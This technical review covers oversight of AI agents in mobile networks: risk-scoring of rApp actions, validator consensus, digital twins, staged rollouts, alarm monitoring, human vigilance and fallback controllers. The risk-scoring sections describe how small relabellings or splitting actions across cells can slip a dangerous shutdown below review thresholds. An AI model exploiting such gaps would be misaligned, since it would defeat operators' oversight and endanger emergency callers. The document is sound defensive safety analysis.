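1 + 3 + 1.5×4 + 2 + 1 + 0 = 13

which is exactly the threshold for the critical level. Three validators judge the proposal and all three must agree. The first, a set of rules, approves the shutdown because the cell's load is zero. The second, a learned model, objects that this is the only emergency coverage in the area, and the third objects that the shutdown would break a minimum coverage commitment. The system blocks the action and notifies the operator.

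The cell stays on, but only narrowly. If the operator labelled the same rApp "supervised" instead of "autonomous", the score would fall to 12, and one validator would decide instead of three that must agree. If that validator were the one that checks load, the cell would be switched off. The lower score makes sense only if a supervisor would catch the mistake within the intervention window, which is very short for emergency calls.

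Other small differences have the same effect, even though the danger to callers does not change. The score is also 12 if the operator counts the shutdown as immediately reversible. If the rApp turns the power down to almost nothing instead of switching the cell off, the action counts as a configuration change and scores 11. In a network without slices, the proposal treats every service as ordinary mobile broadband, and the shutdown scores 10.

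Sharma acknowledges that small changes in the weights can move a decision between levels, and recommends a trial in which the system only logs its grades. The trial would help set thresholds for common decisions, but it would help less with decisions about an area's only emergency cell, which are so rare that months of logs might not contain one. It would be safer to assign any action that could remove emergency coverage to the top level, whatever it scores on the other dimensions. The proposal already has a similar rule in the opposite direction, for requests that only read data.

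The score for recent patterns also has a gap, because the published algorithm counts repeated actions separately for each combination of agent, setting and target. An rApp that switches off 50 different cells in ten minutes therefore scores zero for pattern each time, although the combined effect may be serious. The operator would again need a cap on the running total.

Requiring three validators to approve an action catches more dangerous actions than requiring one only if the validators make different mistakes. If each wrongly approves one dangerous action in ten and their errors are independent, all three will approve one in a thousand, but if they all consult the same out-of-date inventory, they may all approve the same one in ten. Sharma requires validators to differ in model design, training data or method, but any one of these differences satisfies the requirement, so two differently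 designed models could still have learned from the same faulty data. Requiring unanimity also blocks more harmless actions. If each validator independently objects to one harmless action in ten, together they block 27 per cent.

### When validators are missing

The proposal contains two conflicting instructions for when too few validators are available. Sharma's description of the validators requires the system to escalate any high-risk or critical action that lacks their consensus and to notify the operator. Sharma's description of the risk levels instead allows a weaker check. If too few validators respond to a critical action, a single validator decides. If no sufficiently independent validator is available for a high-risk action, the system only checks the action against fixed limits. A critical action is certain to reach a person only if no validator responds.

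This could decide what happens to the emergency cell if the two validators that objected are offline. Under the first instruction, the proposal goes to a person, but under the second, the remaining validator can decide alone, and it approves the shutdown. The "supervised" rApp could face even less scrutiny. If no validators are available, its score of 12 leads to a comparison with fixed limits, and any setting without a defined limit counts as passing.

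Validators are more likely to be unavailable during a fault, since they may depend on the same computers and links as the rest of the network. If the system accepted a weaker check whenever they were missing, it would be least strict when the network is most fragile. Escalating instead would give staff more work when they are busiest. The sensible default depends on what happens if the action waits. The system should hold an energy-saving shutdown until somebody can look at it, because the delay wastes only a little electricity. For an urgent repair, a weaker check could be the better choice, since waiting may prolong an outage.

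### Grades that were wrong in practice

Operators were grading the risk of network changes long before AI agents arrived, and two large outages followed from changes graded as low risk. People made the changes in both cases, but an AI agent's proposals could get the wrong grade for the same reasons.

The Canadian operator Rogers used an algorithm to grade the risk of each phase of a seven-phase network upgrade. According to the CRTC's *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability*, an independent review published by Canada's telecom regulator, the algorithm graded the first phase as high risk and later ones as medium. By the sixth phase, in July 2022, the grade had fallen to low because the earlier phases had gone well. A low grade meant that staff could proceed without extra scrutiny, higher-level approval or laboratory testing, according to the executive summary published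 by the CRTC. The sixth phase included deleting a filter on routing information, which flooded the core routers with data until they crashed and Rogers lost its mobile and fixed networks across Canada.

The success of the earlier changes did not show that deleting this filter was safe, because the deletion was a different operation. The review considers it high risk by the industry's normal standards.

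Sharma's score does not factor in past success, so it would avoid that mistake, but it might still have graded the change too low. If an autonomous agent had proposed the deletion, a plausible score would be 2 for touching several routers, 1 for a configuration change, 6 for the emergency calls carried by the network, 2 for autonomy and 1 for delayed reversal. The total is 12, again one point short of the top level. The scope dimension counts only the elements that a command touches, and the damage at Rogers came from effects that spread far beyond them.

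Nokia was upgrading firewalls for the Australian operator Optus in September 2025 when a change was wrongly labelled. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Triple Zero Outage at Optus* (2025) summarises the review that Optus's board commissioned. The change was labelled "urgent" and "no impact", and the inventory listed the firewall as low risk. These grades let the change bypass a deeper engineering review, TelSoc reports. Three Nokia engineers did review the procedure, but none noticed that it lacked a step to reroute traffic before isolating the firewall. Emergency calls then failed for almost 14 hours. The three reviewers had all worked from the same document, much as three validators might all consult the same inventory.

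### Rakuten Mobile's three tiers

Soldani and colleagues propose choosing the check for each action based on how far its effects could reach. They call this the blast radius, meaning everything in the network that depends, directly or through other components, on what the action changes.

High-impact actions are first simulated in a digital twin, a copy of the network that the operator keeps synchronized with the real one. For routine actions, a lighter model predicts the effects without a full simulation. Real-time loops run too fast for either check, so they work within limits the operator has validated in advance, an approach similar to xTRUCE's rigid constraints.

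An action counts as high-impact if its effects could cross from one administrative domain into another or if no automatic command can undo it. An action goes to the twin if it is high-impact, if the lighter model has not learned from actions of that kind, or if some performance measure is already too close to its limit given the model's margin of error. Any one of these conditions is enough, whereas in Sharma's sum a low score for autonomy can partly offset a high score for emergency services.

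#### What a simulated copy can catch

Nobody has evaluated Rakuten's twin tier, but Auge and colleagues, from Cisco and the Swiss operator Swisscom, have tested a comparable check. Their system, Aether, uses five AI agents to read the description of a planned change, work out which devices it affects, write a test plan and run the tests on a digital twin. The twin's tools compare the network before and after the change to check for unintended effects. People still give the final approval.

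Aether detected every error in tests on synthetic changes and past incidents from a large internet provider, with diagnostic coverage of 92 to 96 per cent. This is a good result for a check that takes minutes, although a fault in a future change may not resemble any of the test cases.

A bigger difficulty is that a copy of the network cannot be both complete and faithful. Auge and colleagues compare four kinds. A mathematical model of routing can cover a very large network but carries no traffic. A simulation adds simplified traffic. An emulation runs the router makers' own software and can reproduce its quirks, but it needs far more computing power and time. A physical replica is the most faithful, but the operator can afford to replicate only a small part of the network. Each kind can miss faults that another would reveal. For example, a model that checks only whether data can reach its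 destination might miss that a change overloads the routers along the way. The CRTC review accordingly recommends laboratory equipment and test scenarios that accurately reflect the live network.

#### The lighter model

Rakuten's second tier needs a model that predicts a range for every performance measure within the blast radius. The system would allow an action only if each range stays entirely within the safe limits throughout the prediction period. Soldani and colleagues set the required confidence at 99 per cent. The system must also confirm that its picture of the network is recent and accurate, and that the proposed situation resembles the model's training data.

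A model can meet the 99 per cent target across all proposed actions and still miss it for the actions the system allows. Suppose the model's range is wrong for 100 of 10,000 proposed actions. If the system allows 5,000 of those actions and all 100 errors are among them, the error rate for actions that reach the network is 2 per cent. Errors could plausibly cluster this way because a falsely reassuring prediction can lead the system to allow a bad action. Soldani and colleagues therefore require the 99 per cent to hold for the allowed actions alone, and acknowledge that nobody has measured whether it does. They would keep checking the error rate in service, expecting about 100 errors per 10,000 actions and escalating if there were more than 200.

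If any part of the check is unavailable, the system refuses the action and queues it for human review. If nobody responds before a deadline, the refusal stands. This is stricter than Sharma's rule that a missing limit counts as a pass, and it is the better default for most actions. Soldani and colleagues make one exception, for emergency measures that the operator has already tested on the twin, such as slowing traffic, isolating a component or revoking an agent's credentials. Without this exception, an attacker could disable the network's defences by stalling the check.

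#### What Rakuten Mobile actually runs

The three tiers are a proposal. Rakuten Mobile has deployed a much simpler automated loop that saves energy in the radio network. TM Forum scored the loop 4.0 in February 2026, after assessing the method and the supporting evidence but not the network's actual performance.

The loop collects data every 15 minutes, forecasts demand and decides separately for each cell. Much of its safety comes from the few actions it can take. It can turn off two of a 4G cell's four transmitters or take a 5G cell out of service, but it has no command for switching off a 4G cell. If performance drops, it reverses the action and waits before trying again. After repeated failures, it opens a ticket for staff and stops acting on the affected equipment.

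This design relies on reversing mistakes more than on predicting them. That is reasonable when the worst likely result is temporarily slower service. But with 15-minute data, the loop could take a quarter of an hour or longer to react to a bad action, which would be far too slow if the action cut off emergency calls.

### AI that repairs network configurations

Language-model agents could propose a much wider range of changes than Rakuten's energy loop. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on such agents up to August 2026. It reports comparatively strong evidence for agents that read data and diagnose faults, and much less for agents that change configurations or run closed loops.

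One study that does measure configuration changes is *Evaluating Agentic Configuration Repair for Computer Networks*, by Asadli, Hoffman and colleagues at ETH Zurich (2026). It tested language models on 231 broken configurations for computer networks of up to 754 nodes. Each network had a list of requirements, such as "router A must be able to reach this address", some of which the faults had broken. The study's two measures are shares of the same total, which is the requirements broken at the start plus those that the repair broke. The fix score is the share that the repair restored. The regression rate, which measures safety, is the share that worked before the repair and failed after it. If 100 requirements are broken and a repair restores 45 but breaks 4 others, the fix score is 45/104, or 43 per cent, and the regression rate is 4/104, or about 4 per cent.

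The researchers first compared models that had to answer in one attempt with agents that could look up the relevant files and edit them step by step. The agents did 12 per cent better on average at repair and 17 per cent better at safety. For open models, regression rates fell from as much as 34.2 per cent to under 6 per cent. None of the agents in this comparison could test a repair before submitting it.

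Asadli and colleagues then gave two of the agents access to a verifier, a program that calculates how the edited network would forward traffic and reports which requirements hold.

| Model | Verifier | Fix score | Regression rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | No | 45.2% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | Yes | 40.8% | 1.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | No | 18.6% | 5.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Yes | 20.0% | 2.9% |

The verifier made both agents safer, but GPT-5 mini also repaired less, perhaps because it edited more cautiously. Both agents use small models, so larger ones may repair much more.

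Some regressions remained even though the verifier could reveal every one of them, because the agents could submit repairs that still contained errors. The verifier's results were only advisory in this experiment, but an operator could make the verifier a guardrail by refusing any repair with a regression. That would have cut the measured rate to zero, but it would also have discarded some repairs that did more good than harm. The accepted repairs could still be unsafe, since the verifier works offline and cannot diagnose temporary disruptions or poor performance. Asadli and colleagues suggest that a person should approve high-risk changes.

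### Limiting the harm of a change that passed

Any check can miss something, so an operator can first apply a change to a small part of the network and extend it only if the results are good. Engineers call this a staged or canary rollout. Bilal and colleagues always require it for autonomous agents, and the more an agent is allowed to do, the more they require its operator to specify about the stages and the measurements that trigger a reversal.

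In a network of 10,000 cells, a change that disables every cell it reaches will disable only 100 if the first stage has 100 cells. Rarer faults are harder to catch. If a change breaks a fraction f of cells at random, the chance that a first stage of n cells contains no broken cell is

(1 − f)ⁿ

If a change breaks one cell in 200, a first stage of 100 cells will show no failures 61 per cent of the time. The operator would need about 600 cells to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one. But faults tend to depend on the type of equipment or its location, so a small first stage that covers every type can be more useful than a larger one drawn from a single district.

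The success of one stage is good evidence that the next will succeed only if both make the same change in the same way. Optus had successfully upgraded 15 of 18 firewalls when, on the sixteenth, the engineer isolated the firewall without rerouting its traffic. According to Surfing Complexity, nobody had isolated the equipment in the previous six upgrades of that type, and the engineer did so as a precaution. The earlier upgrades had therefore succeeded with a different procedure. Upgrading in stages did confine the resulting failure of emergency calls to part of the country, but Optus monitored these calls as a national total, which hid the failure.

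For staging to limit damage, the effects of a change also have to stay within the stage. Rogers removed a filter from its distribution routers, and within two minutes all the core gateways had begun to fail. Rogers had scheduled several changes for that night, and engineers at first tried to reverse the wrong one.

Some routers can restore their previous configuration after a set time unless somebody confirms the new one, which protects the network if the engineer making a change is asleep or cut off. Rogers had not set this up on its core or distribution routers. It is unclear from the CRTC review whether it would have helped on the distribution routers, and restoring the distribution routers' old settings would not by itself have restarted core routers that had already crashed.

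## Monitoring and dashboards

A change that passes every check can still do harm once it reaches the network, and somebody then has to notice in time to respond. Operators rely on telemetry for this. Software collects and averages the measurements, compares the averages with normal values and raises an alarm when something looks wrong. The alarm appears on a dashboard, where operations staff have to see it and work out what it means. Every step takes time, and several discard detail that the staff may need.

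### From the radio to the screen

The most detailed measurements are samples of the radio signal. Base stations often process these locally, because sending them to the RICs could saturate the network and expose users' information (Mayhoub, Xu et al., *From Telemetry to Intelligence*, 2026). Instead, the base station sends the faster RIC summary figures such as data rate, delay and the share of radio blocks in use. Each figure describes a phone, cell or slice over a period of time. The operator's management system collects fault alarms and longer-term counters.

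If a counter covers 15 minutes, a problem that starts at a random moment stays invisible for an average of seven and a half minutes. *Every Alarm Has a Cause* (Mandarapu and Kunkunuru, 2026) describes the effect of this delay in a telecom alarm simulator. In the first version, base stations noticed a dead neighbour almost at once, and 20.5 per cent of alarms came less than a second after the previous one, compared with 1.9 per cent in real data. That share fell to 4.1 per cent once each simulated base station checked its neighbours on its own 15-minute cycle, as live ones do. The alarms from a single fault can therefore arrive over a period of 15 minutes, and the first few may not show how serious it is.

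Averaging hides faults that are brief or that affect few people. A complete loss of service for ten seconds lowers a 15-minute average by about 1 per cent. If one phone out of 200 in a cell loses service, the cell's average falls by half a per cent, even if its user was calling an ambulance. When one cell is overloaded and its neighbour is empty, their average load can look normal.

An average can improve as the service gets worse. Suppose 90 phones in a cell each receive 10 megabits per second, and ten phones at its edge each receive 1. The average is 9.1. If an xApp then cuts power and the ten distant phones lose their connection, they drop out of the calculation and the average rises to 10. An operator can catch this by also counting failed connection attempts, recording the worst result in each cell and tracking emergency calls separately by area, which Optus did not do. Mayhoub and colleagues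 describe an xApp that reads connection requests directly to detect a flood of malicious ones early.

Some equipment fails without raising any alarm. A site that loses power cannot report the loss, so the dashboard shows only alarms from the equipment around it. In Mandarapu and Kunkunuru's simulation, the failed component raised no alarm in 20 of 70 faults. For power failures, every method that searched only the devices with alarms rarely or never found the failed component. Two methods that also searched the network map for silent devices found it in 100 and 83 per cent of cases. If a dashboard lists only active alarms, the person reading it has to do this search.

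### Why most alarms are false

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats monitoring as a signal detection task, in which a person or program looks for signs of trouble amid normal activity. The detector's sensitivity is the share of harmful decisions it flags (hits), and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless decisions it flags. How much to trust an alarm also depends on the base rate, the share of all decisions that are harmful.

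The invented network of 10,000 cells makes 864 million decisions a day. Suppose one in a million is harmful, and a detector has 99 per cent sensitivity and a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent. In a day it would produce roughly these results:

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful decisions | 855 | 9 |
| Harmless decisions | 864,000 | 863,135,000 |

With base rate p, sensitivity s and false-alarm rate f, the probability that an alarm is true is

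sp ÷ (sp + f(1 − p))

which here is about one in a thousand. Checking each alarm for two minutes would keep 1,200 people busy around the clock. That is a thousandth of the number needed to approve every decision, and still far too many.

Expecting an alarm to be right because the detector is so accurate is called the base-rate fallacy. In *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026) credit the researcher Axelsson with showing that this fallacy is a basic obstacle to sorting computer security alerts. Raising sensitivity to 100 per cent would hardly help, since it would add only nine true alarms. For half of the alarms to be true, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in a million.

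An operator can reduce false alarms by requiring two alarms in a row. If the detector's errors were independent, false alarms would fall to 864 a day, and the detector would still catch 98 per cent of harmful decisions whose effects last long enough to be checked twice. But real errors tend to cluster, so the improvement would be much smaller. The operator can also raise the threshold at which an alarm sounds, but the detector would then miss more harm. *Adaptive Alarm Threshold Prediction in 4G Mobile Networks* (2026) notes that the earlier telecom research it reviews sorted, grouped or learned from alarms without examining what threshold should have produced them.

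People also become worse at recognising true alarms when those alarms are rare. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) describes an experiment by Dutt and colleagues in which people judged simulated security alarms. Some had trained on sets in which 52 per cent of the alarms were true, and others on sets in which 12 per cent were. When both groups judged a set in which 32 per cent were true, those who had trained with more true alarms caught more threats and raised fewer false alarms.

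### What grouping changes

One fault can set off many alarms, so software groups those that seem to share a cause. *EvoCause* (Zan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes data from a live telecom network in which 485,681 alarms belong to 10,922 incidents, an average of 44 each. Perfect grouping would cut the number of items on the screen by almost 98 per cent. Totogi, which sells such software, reports a 97 per cent reduction at a large operator that had been receiving more than 1.2 million alarms a week.

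Grouping reduces the number of false alarms much less, unless they also share a cause. If the 855 true alarms in the example came in clusters of 44, they would collapse into about 19 incidents, but independent false alarms would stay separate. Staff would then have 19 real incidents among 864,000 false alarms, or one in 45,000 instead of one in a thousand. Grouping would shorten the list slightly but give staff less reason to trust each entry.

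Grouping alarms can also hide a fault. If two faults occur close together, the software may group the second fault's alarms with the first's, and someone who has already explained the incident has little reason to reopen it. For this reason, Mandarapu and Kunkunuru designed their tests to include overlapping faults and wrongly grouped alarms.

### How many alarms a person can handle

Oil refineries and chemical plants have dealt with excessive alarms for decades, and their guidelines include numerical limits. According to ABB, a maker of industrial control systems, the guideline EEMUA 191 recommends an average of less than one alarm every ten minutes in steady operation and fewer than ten in the first ten minutes after a major upset. Emerson, another maker, says that under EEMUA 191 and the standards ISA-18.2 and IEC 62682, one person can manage at most 12 alarms an hour over the long term.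 The chemical engineers' institution IChemE, drawing on the same guidance, gives more than ten alarms in ten minutes as an example of an alarm flood, which ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes.

Networks produce far more alerts than this. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers*, by Yang, Chen and colleagues, analyses four years of alerts at the security centre of an American supercomputing facility, where a team of nine received between 24,000 and 134,000 a day. IBM's *How T-Mobile uses AIOps to maximize efficiency and reliability*, which advertises the company's alarm software, reports that T-Mobile's merged network produced about 3 million new faults a day after it bought Sprint.

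| | Per ten minutes |
|---|---|
| EEMUA 191 target for one person | under 1 |
| Most that one person can manage | 2 |
| Alarm flood | over 10 |
| Security centre with nine staff (Yang and colleagues) | 167–931 |
| Large operator before grouping (Totogi) | 1,190 |
| The same operator after grouping (Totogi) | 36 |
| Merged T-Mobile network (IBM) | 20,800 |
| Invented detector for 10,000 cells | 6,000 |

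The comparison is rough because the industrial limits apply to alarms that one person must act on, while the network figures count every alarm the equipment raised for a whole team, including some that software handled. The industrial limits are also based largely on the experience of the companies that wrote them. Even so, after removing 97 per cent of its alarms, the large operator would need 18 people on duty at all times to stay within the maximum manageable rate.

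Alarms can flood staff even when the average rate is low. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru examined real alarms from 55 devices over 243 days, averaging about one every ten minutes. But half of the gaps between alarms were 132 seconds or shorter, because alarms arrive in bursts. A larger incident can produce thousands of alarms across a network, according to TM Forum's *Agentic NOC*.

Ndichu and colleagues report that security analysts who cannot keep up with alerts suppress whole categories of them, skim for those marked severe and rely too heavily on the software's severity scores. Most of the alerts they ignore are harmless. In Yang and colleagues' data, 49 per cent had an innocent explanation and only 0.01 per cent related to successful attacks. Yet 4 of the 11 successful attacks in those four years raised no network alert.

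### People who watch automation

Even a perfect alarm system would depend on the person who reads it. Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automating routine work leaves people with the hardest part of the job, watching for the unexpected, and takes away the practice that kept them good at it, as summarized in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026). *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) extends the argument to AI agents and claims that oversight itself wears down the abilities it requires.

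#### Lapses of attention

People are bad at watching for rare events. In a classic experiment, the psychologist Mackworth had people look for infrequent signals on a simulated radar display. Their accuracy fell markedly within the first 30 minutes. *Wearable Sensor Fusion for Psychophysiological Arousal Recognition in Air Traffic Control* calls this decline one of the most robust findings in research on attention. The psychologist Hancock has objected that it may be a product of the laboratory, where people have to watch something that means nothing to them. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* cites studies of automated driving, surveillance and military monitoring in response, in which people's ability to detect critical events also declined.

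*Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance* (Ficarella, Maille and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 volunteers on a task closer to modern supervision. The volunteers watched a simplified aircraft display for about 90 minutes and judged whether each significant change by the autopilot followed a rule. The changes came 8 to 92 seconds apart. Volunteers reacted more slowly after longer waits and gave no answer in about 10 per cent of trials. They were few, young and not pilots, so the exact figures will not carry over to a control centre. But waits during a night shift can easily be much longer than 92 seconds.

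#### Slow recovery

When automation fails, the person taking over first has to understand the situation. Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, measured this delay with 204 students in simulated air traffic control. For half, the automation moved aircraft that were on a collision course. For the others, it only highlighted pairs of aircraft that might collide, and the students had to judge each pair and act. In both groups the automation missed 6 of 30 conflicts.

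Students whose automation acted by itself took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve the conflicts it had missed than students whose automation only highlighted conflicts. Both groups resolved about the same number of these missed conflicts, but the students with highlighting raised more false alarms and had more work. A 12-second delay hardly matters for slow downloads, but it could use up the whole intervention window for an emergency call.

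The odds of a student resolving a missed conflict also fell by a factor of 1.75 for each point their workload rose above their own average on a ten-point scale. That is a bad sign for outages, when control centre staff are busiest. The automation in this experiment failed one time in five, which kept the students alert to failures. People might react even more slowly to network software that fails once in several months.

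#### Misplaced confidence

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) is the study closest to the work of supervising AI agents. The researchers asked 36 people to complete six short programming tasks with an AI agent that wrote the code. In two tasks the code was correct, in two it had a fault that made the automatic checks fail, and in the remaining two it had a fault that the checks did not reveal. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

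Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden faults (39 per cent). In 79 per cent of the tasks where they left the fault in place, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5. Beginners fixed 17 per cent of the faults and advanced programmers 57 per cent. Experience with AI agents made no difference. A telecom operator would therefore learn very little about the quality of its staff's supervision by asking whether they are satisfied with it.

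A visible failure made participants more careful, but apparently not for long. They fixed 50 per cent of the hidden faults that came immediately after a task with failed checks, but only 1 in 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from six people, but the pattern is still worrying for network supervision, where thousands of correct decisions may separate a visible failure from the next hidden one.

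Measuring how active people are would not solve the problem either. Participants who found a fault spent a smaller share of their time typing than those who missed it, presumably because they were reading and thinking. Neither heart rate nor eye movements reliably predicted who would succeed. Time spent was a better sign, as participants spent 10.8 minutes on the faults they fixed and 5.8 on those they missed. An operator can test its staff more directly by inserting harmless simulated faults into the monitoring system and counting how many they find.

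### Explanations and logs

There is only weak evidence that explaining each decision to the supervisor helps them catch errors. In the experiment in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, an automated aid recommended manoeuvres, sometimes the worse one. Participants followed the bad advice 60.6 per cent of the time when the aid explained itself and 51.3 per cent when it did not. The difference could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the explanations helped. With or without explanations, participants followed bad advice less often than good advice, so they were not simply obeying the aid.

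In a fast loop, nobody could read an explanation in time to act on it. Explanations are more useful when staff investigate a fault afterwards and can check them against a log.

A live display is useful only during the intervention window, so it has to show a few things quickly. The log has to be complete because nobody knows in advance which decision an investigator will ask about. Yang and colleagues found that the security team detected 66 per cent of successful attacks on the same day, but the investigations that followed took 53 days on average.

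To reconstruct a decision, an investigator needs the measurements the software received, its version, the action it proposed, the action the network carried out, the alarms staff saw and how staff responded. The log has to record the measurements before any averaging, because averaging removes detail that nobody can recover. If each record takes one kilobyte, the 10,000-cell network would produce 864 gigabytes a day, or about 46 terabytes over a 53-day investigation, which a large operator could easily store.

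Bilal and colleagues recommend keeping an evidence trace for language-model agents, a record of how the agent used its tools, so that a reviewer can judge whether the evidence justified the action. The trace is easier to verify than the agent's own account of its reasons. For example, a reviewer can see from the trace that an agent restarted a router without looking up the router's status, even if the agent's explanation sounds convincing.

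Logs can improve future supervision if people learn from them. After three tasks, Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how their solutions had performed. The share of hidden faults they fixed rose from 28 per cent in the first round to 51 per cent in the second. Practice may account for some of the gain, but control centre staff who never find out which harmful decisions they missed have little chance to improve.

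### Whether only AI can monitor AI

Nik Kairinos, who heads RAIDS AI, a company that sells AI monitoring, says in Developing Telecoms' *AI governance* that "the only thing that can keep up with AI is AI". He is right that people cannot keep up, but the monitor doesn't have to be AI, because ordinary software is just as fast. A simple program can count how many cells are asleep and measure how long it has been since a cell last reported.

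Simple software can also do well at tasks that seem to require intelligence. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru compared ways of finding the device that caused an incident. Their simplest good rule picks the device that raised the earliest critical alarm. It was right in 26 of 40 simulated incidents, while a language model with the same information was right in 24, or 25 when it could also query the network map. These differences are too small to rank the methods, and the simulation helped the rule by marking the original fault as critical more reliably than a real network might. On real alarms, the rule was right 77 per cent of the time, the best result among four simple rules. These results give no evidence that an operator needs a language model for this job.

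AI can be more useful for building a monitor than for running it. Zan and colleagues used a language model to suggest corrections to a map of which types of alarm trigger which others. Ordinary code checked the corrections and kept the map that best matched experts' diagnoses of past incidents. On simulated data, this raised by 9.4 percentage points the share of incidents in which the map identified every cause correctly. Once in service, the map works without the language model, so it is fast and an engineer can inspect it.

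Learned detectors are useful when nobody can specify in advance what a fault will look like. Like other detectors, though, they can produce mostly false alarms when faults are rare, and few have been shown to work in live operation. Ndichu and colleagues reviewed 87 core studies of AI that screens security alerts and found that only a small number had tested it in a working security centre.

An AI monitor that summarises the network for staff could also omit a critical alarm. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* reports that models given a specific task can leave out safety-critical signals they would otherwise have mentioned. It warns that a clinician relying on such a model probably won't find the missing signal alone. Operations staff who read only an AI's summary of the alarms would probably miss such omissions too, so an operator should send a few critical signals, such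 as failed emergency calls, straight to their screens.

An alarm from any monitoring software has no effect until someone or something acts on it. When the intervention window is shorter than the time a person needs to understand the problem, the monitor has to be able to stop the AI without waiting for a person.

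## Fallback modes and the outages in which they failed

Once a monitor has stopped the AI, a fallback mode has to run the network function, because the phones in the cell still need service. Its designers have to choose what triggers it, what replaces the AI and how quickly the switch must happen. They also have to plan the return to normal, which in several large outages took longer than repairing the original fault.

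### Triggers and replacements

Most fallbacks start because the AI fails to answer in time, a measurement crosses a limit, conditions no longer resemble those the AI was built for, or a person orders the fallback.

A timeout is the easiest trigger to build, but it detects only a missing response. In its *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, describes this problem in an October 2025 outage. AWS had designed its customer support site to bypass an account-data system whenever that system failed to respond. During the outage the system returned invalid data, so the bypass never started and the site locked out legitimate customers for almost three hours. A language model that returned a well-formed but wrong plan would also pass a timeout check.

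A limit on a measurement, such as delay, can catch a wrong answer through its effects, but some harm may already have happened. A check for unfamiliar conditions can act sooner, but somebody has to set the threshold, and a strict one might switch off the AI whenever traffic is unusual, as on New Year's Eve. A person's command is the slowest trigger, but the person may know something that isn't in the telemetry, such as a flood warning.

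The replacement can take several forms, each with its own weakness:

| What takes over | What it does well | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Last valid settings | Needs no calculation | Traffic changes and the settings no longer fit |
| Rule-based controller | Adapts, and engineers can test it in advance | Lacks good measurements or enough capacity |
| Rollback to an earlier configuration | Removes a faulty change | Does not repair what the change has already broken |
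| Frozen configuration | Prevents further bad changes | Also prevents useful ones |
| Isolation of the faulty part | Keeps the fault from spreading | Ends the service that the part provided |
| Standby system | Replaces the whole function | Is too small, out of date or unfamiliar to staff |

An operator can use several fallback modes in turn. xTRUCE, for example, can resend a verified earlier action when one calculation is late. If the calculations kept failing, a rule-based controller could take over.

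The right choice can differ even between settings in the same base station. If the faster RIC stops responding, the base station should still be able to serve phones, because the scheduler runs inside the base station. It can either keep the settings that xApps have changed or return to its own defaults. Suppose an xApp has put half of a district's cells to sleep for the night and the RIC fails at four in the morning. Cells that keep their last setting will still be asleep when people wake up, so the default is better. But if an xApp has given extra capacity to firefighters at a large fire, returning to the default would take that capacity away during the emergency. An operator therefore needs to specify this behaviour for each setting and test it by disconnecting the RIC from every make of base station in the network.

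### Switching while recovery is still possible

In 2001 the computer scientist Lui Sha described a design called Simplex, which lets an operator use complicated software without proving that it is safe. The complicated controller runs the system in normal conditions, while a simple controller that engineers have verified stands by. A monitor watches the system and switches control to the simple controller if the system gets too close to an unsafe state. Safety then depends on the simple controller, the monitor and the switch, all of which are small enough to check thoroughly.

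The monitor must act before the system leaves its recovery region, the set of conditions from which the simple controller can still bring it back without breaking a limit. Some time will pass between the first sign of trouble and the takeover, and the system may get worse throughout. For a single quantity that rises as things go wrong, the condition is

h + r × (detection time + switching time) < H

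Here h is the level at which the monitor reacts, r is the fastest rate at which the quantity can rise, and H is the highest level from which the simple controller can recover.

In a hypothetical example, a network slice for emergency services receives 6 megabits of data per second. A faulty AI controller cuts its capacity to zero, so the queue grows by 6 megabits per second. Service fails if the queue exceeds 3 megabits. The simple controller can give the slice 10 megabits per second, which shrinks the queue as soon as it takes over, so H is 3 megabits. If detection takes 0.1 seconds and switching takes 0.2, the queue grows by 1.8 megabits during that time. The monitor must therefore react before the queue reaches 1.2 megabits.

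If the monitor received measurements only once a minute, the queue could grow by 360 megabits between measurements, and no threshold would be low enough for the monitor to respond in time. The operator would then need a guardrail to prevent the AI from starving the slice.

The recovery region also depends on how much traffic the simple controller can handle. If a major accident raised the slice's traffic to 12 megabits per second, the queue would grow even under the simple controller, and a perfectly timed switch would not save the service. A fallback that can handle ordinary traffic may therefore be inadequate in an emergency, when people need it most.

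Reacting earlier leaves more room for delay, but it also takes the AI out of service more often without good reason. The loss may be small, since in the slice simulation by Eftekhari and colleagues, a fixed rule restored service within ten steps more often than the full AI system did. However, a system that keeps switching controllers can be less stable than either controller alone.

Simplex is easiest to apply to a single machine whose behaviour engineers can describe with equations. Cells in a radio network, however, affect one another. A simple controller that raises power in one cell also increases interference in neighbouring cells, so verifying it in one cell does not show what will happen if thousands of cells switch to it at once.

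### When the language model stops answering

A language model on the slower RIC can become unavailable even when the radio network is working normally, for instance if the model's host has an outage. *Agentic AI-RAN* (He, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller designed to lose its language model gradually, without interrupting service.

The model runs about once a minute. It summarises the state of the network, sets a capacity budget for each slice and chooses which controllers should be active. The faster RIC carries out this plan without querying the model. If the model times out, the faster RIC continues with the last validated plan, while the slower RIC retrieves the most recent vetted policy from its memory. The system logs the timeout for the operator to review.

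Before each step of the old plan, the faster RIC checks the predicted risk of breaking a service promise, how uncertain that prediction is, the resources used so far, the number of cells affected and the pace of recent changes. If a check fails, it takes a smaller step, waits or reverses course. After repeated failures, it returns to a vetted baseline. To avoid swinging back and forth, it also may not reverse a change within a set period unless a safety limit requires it.

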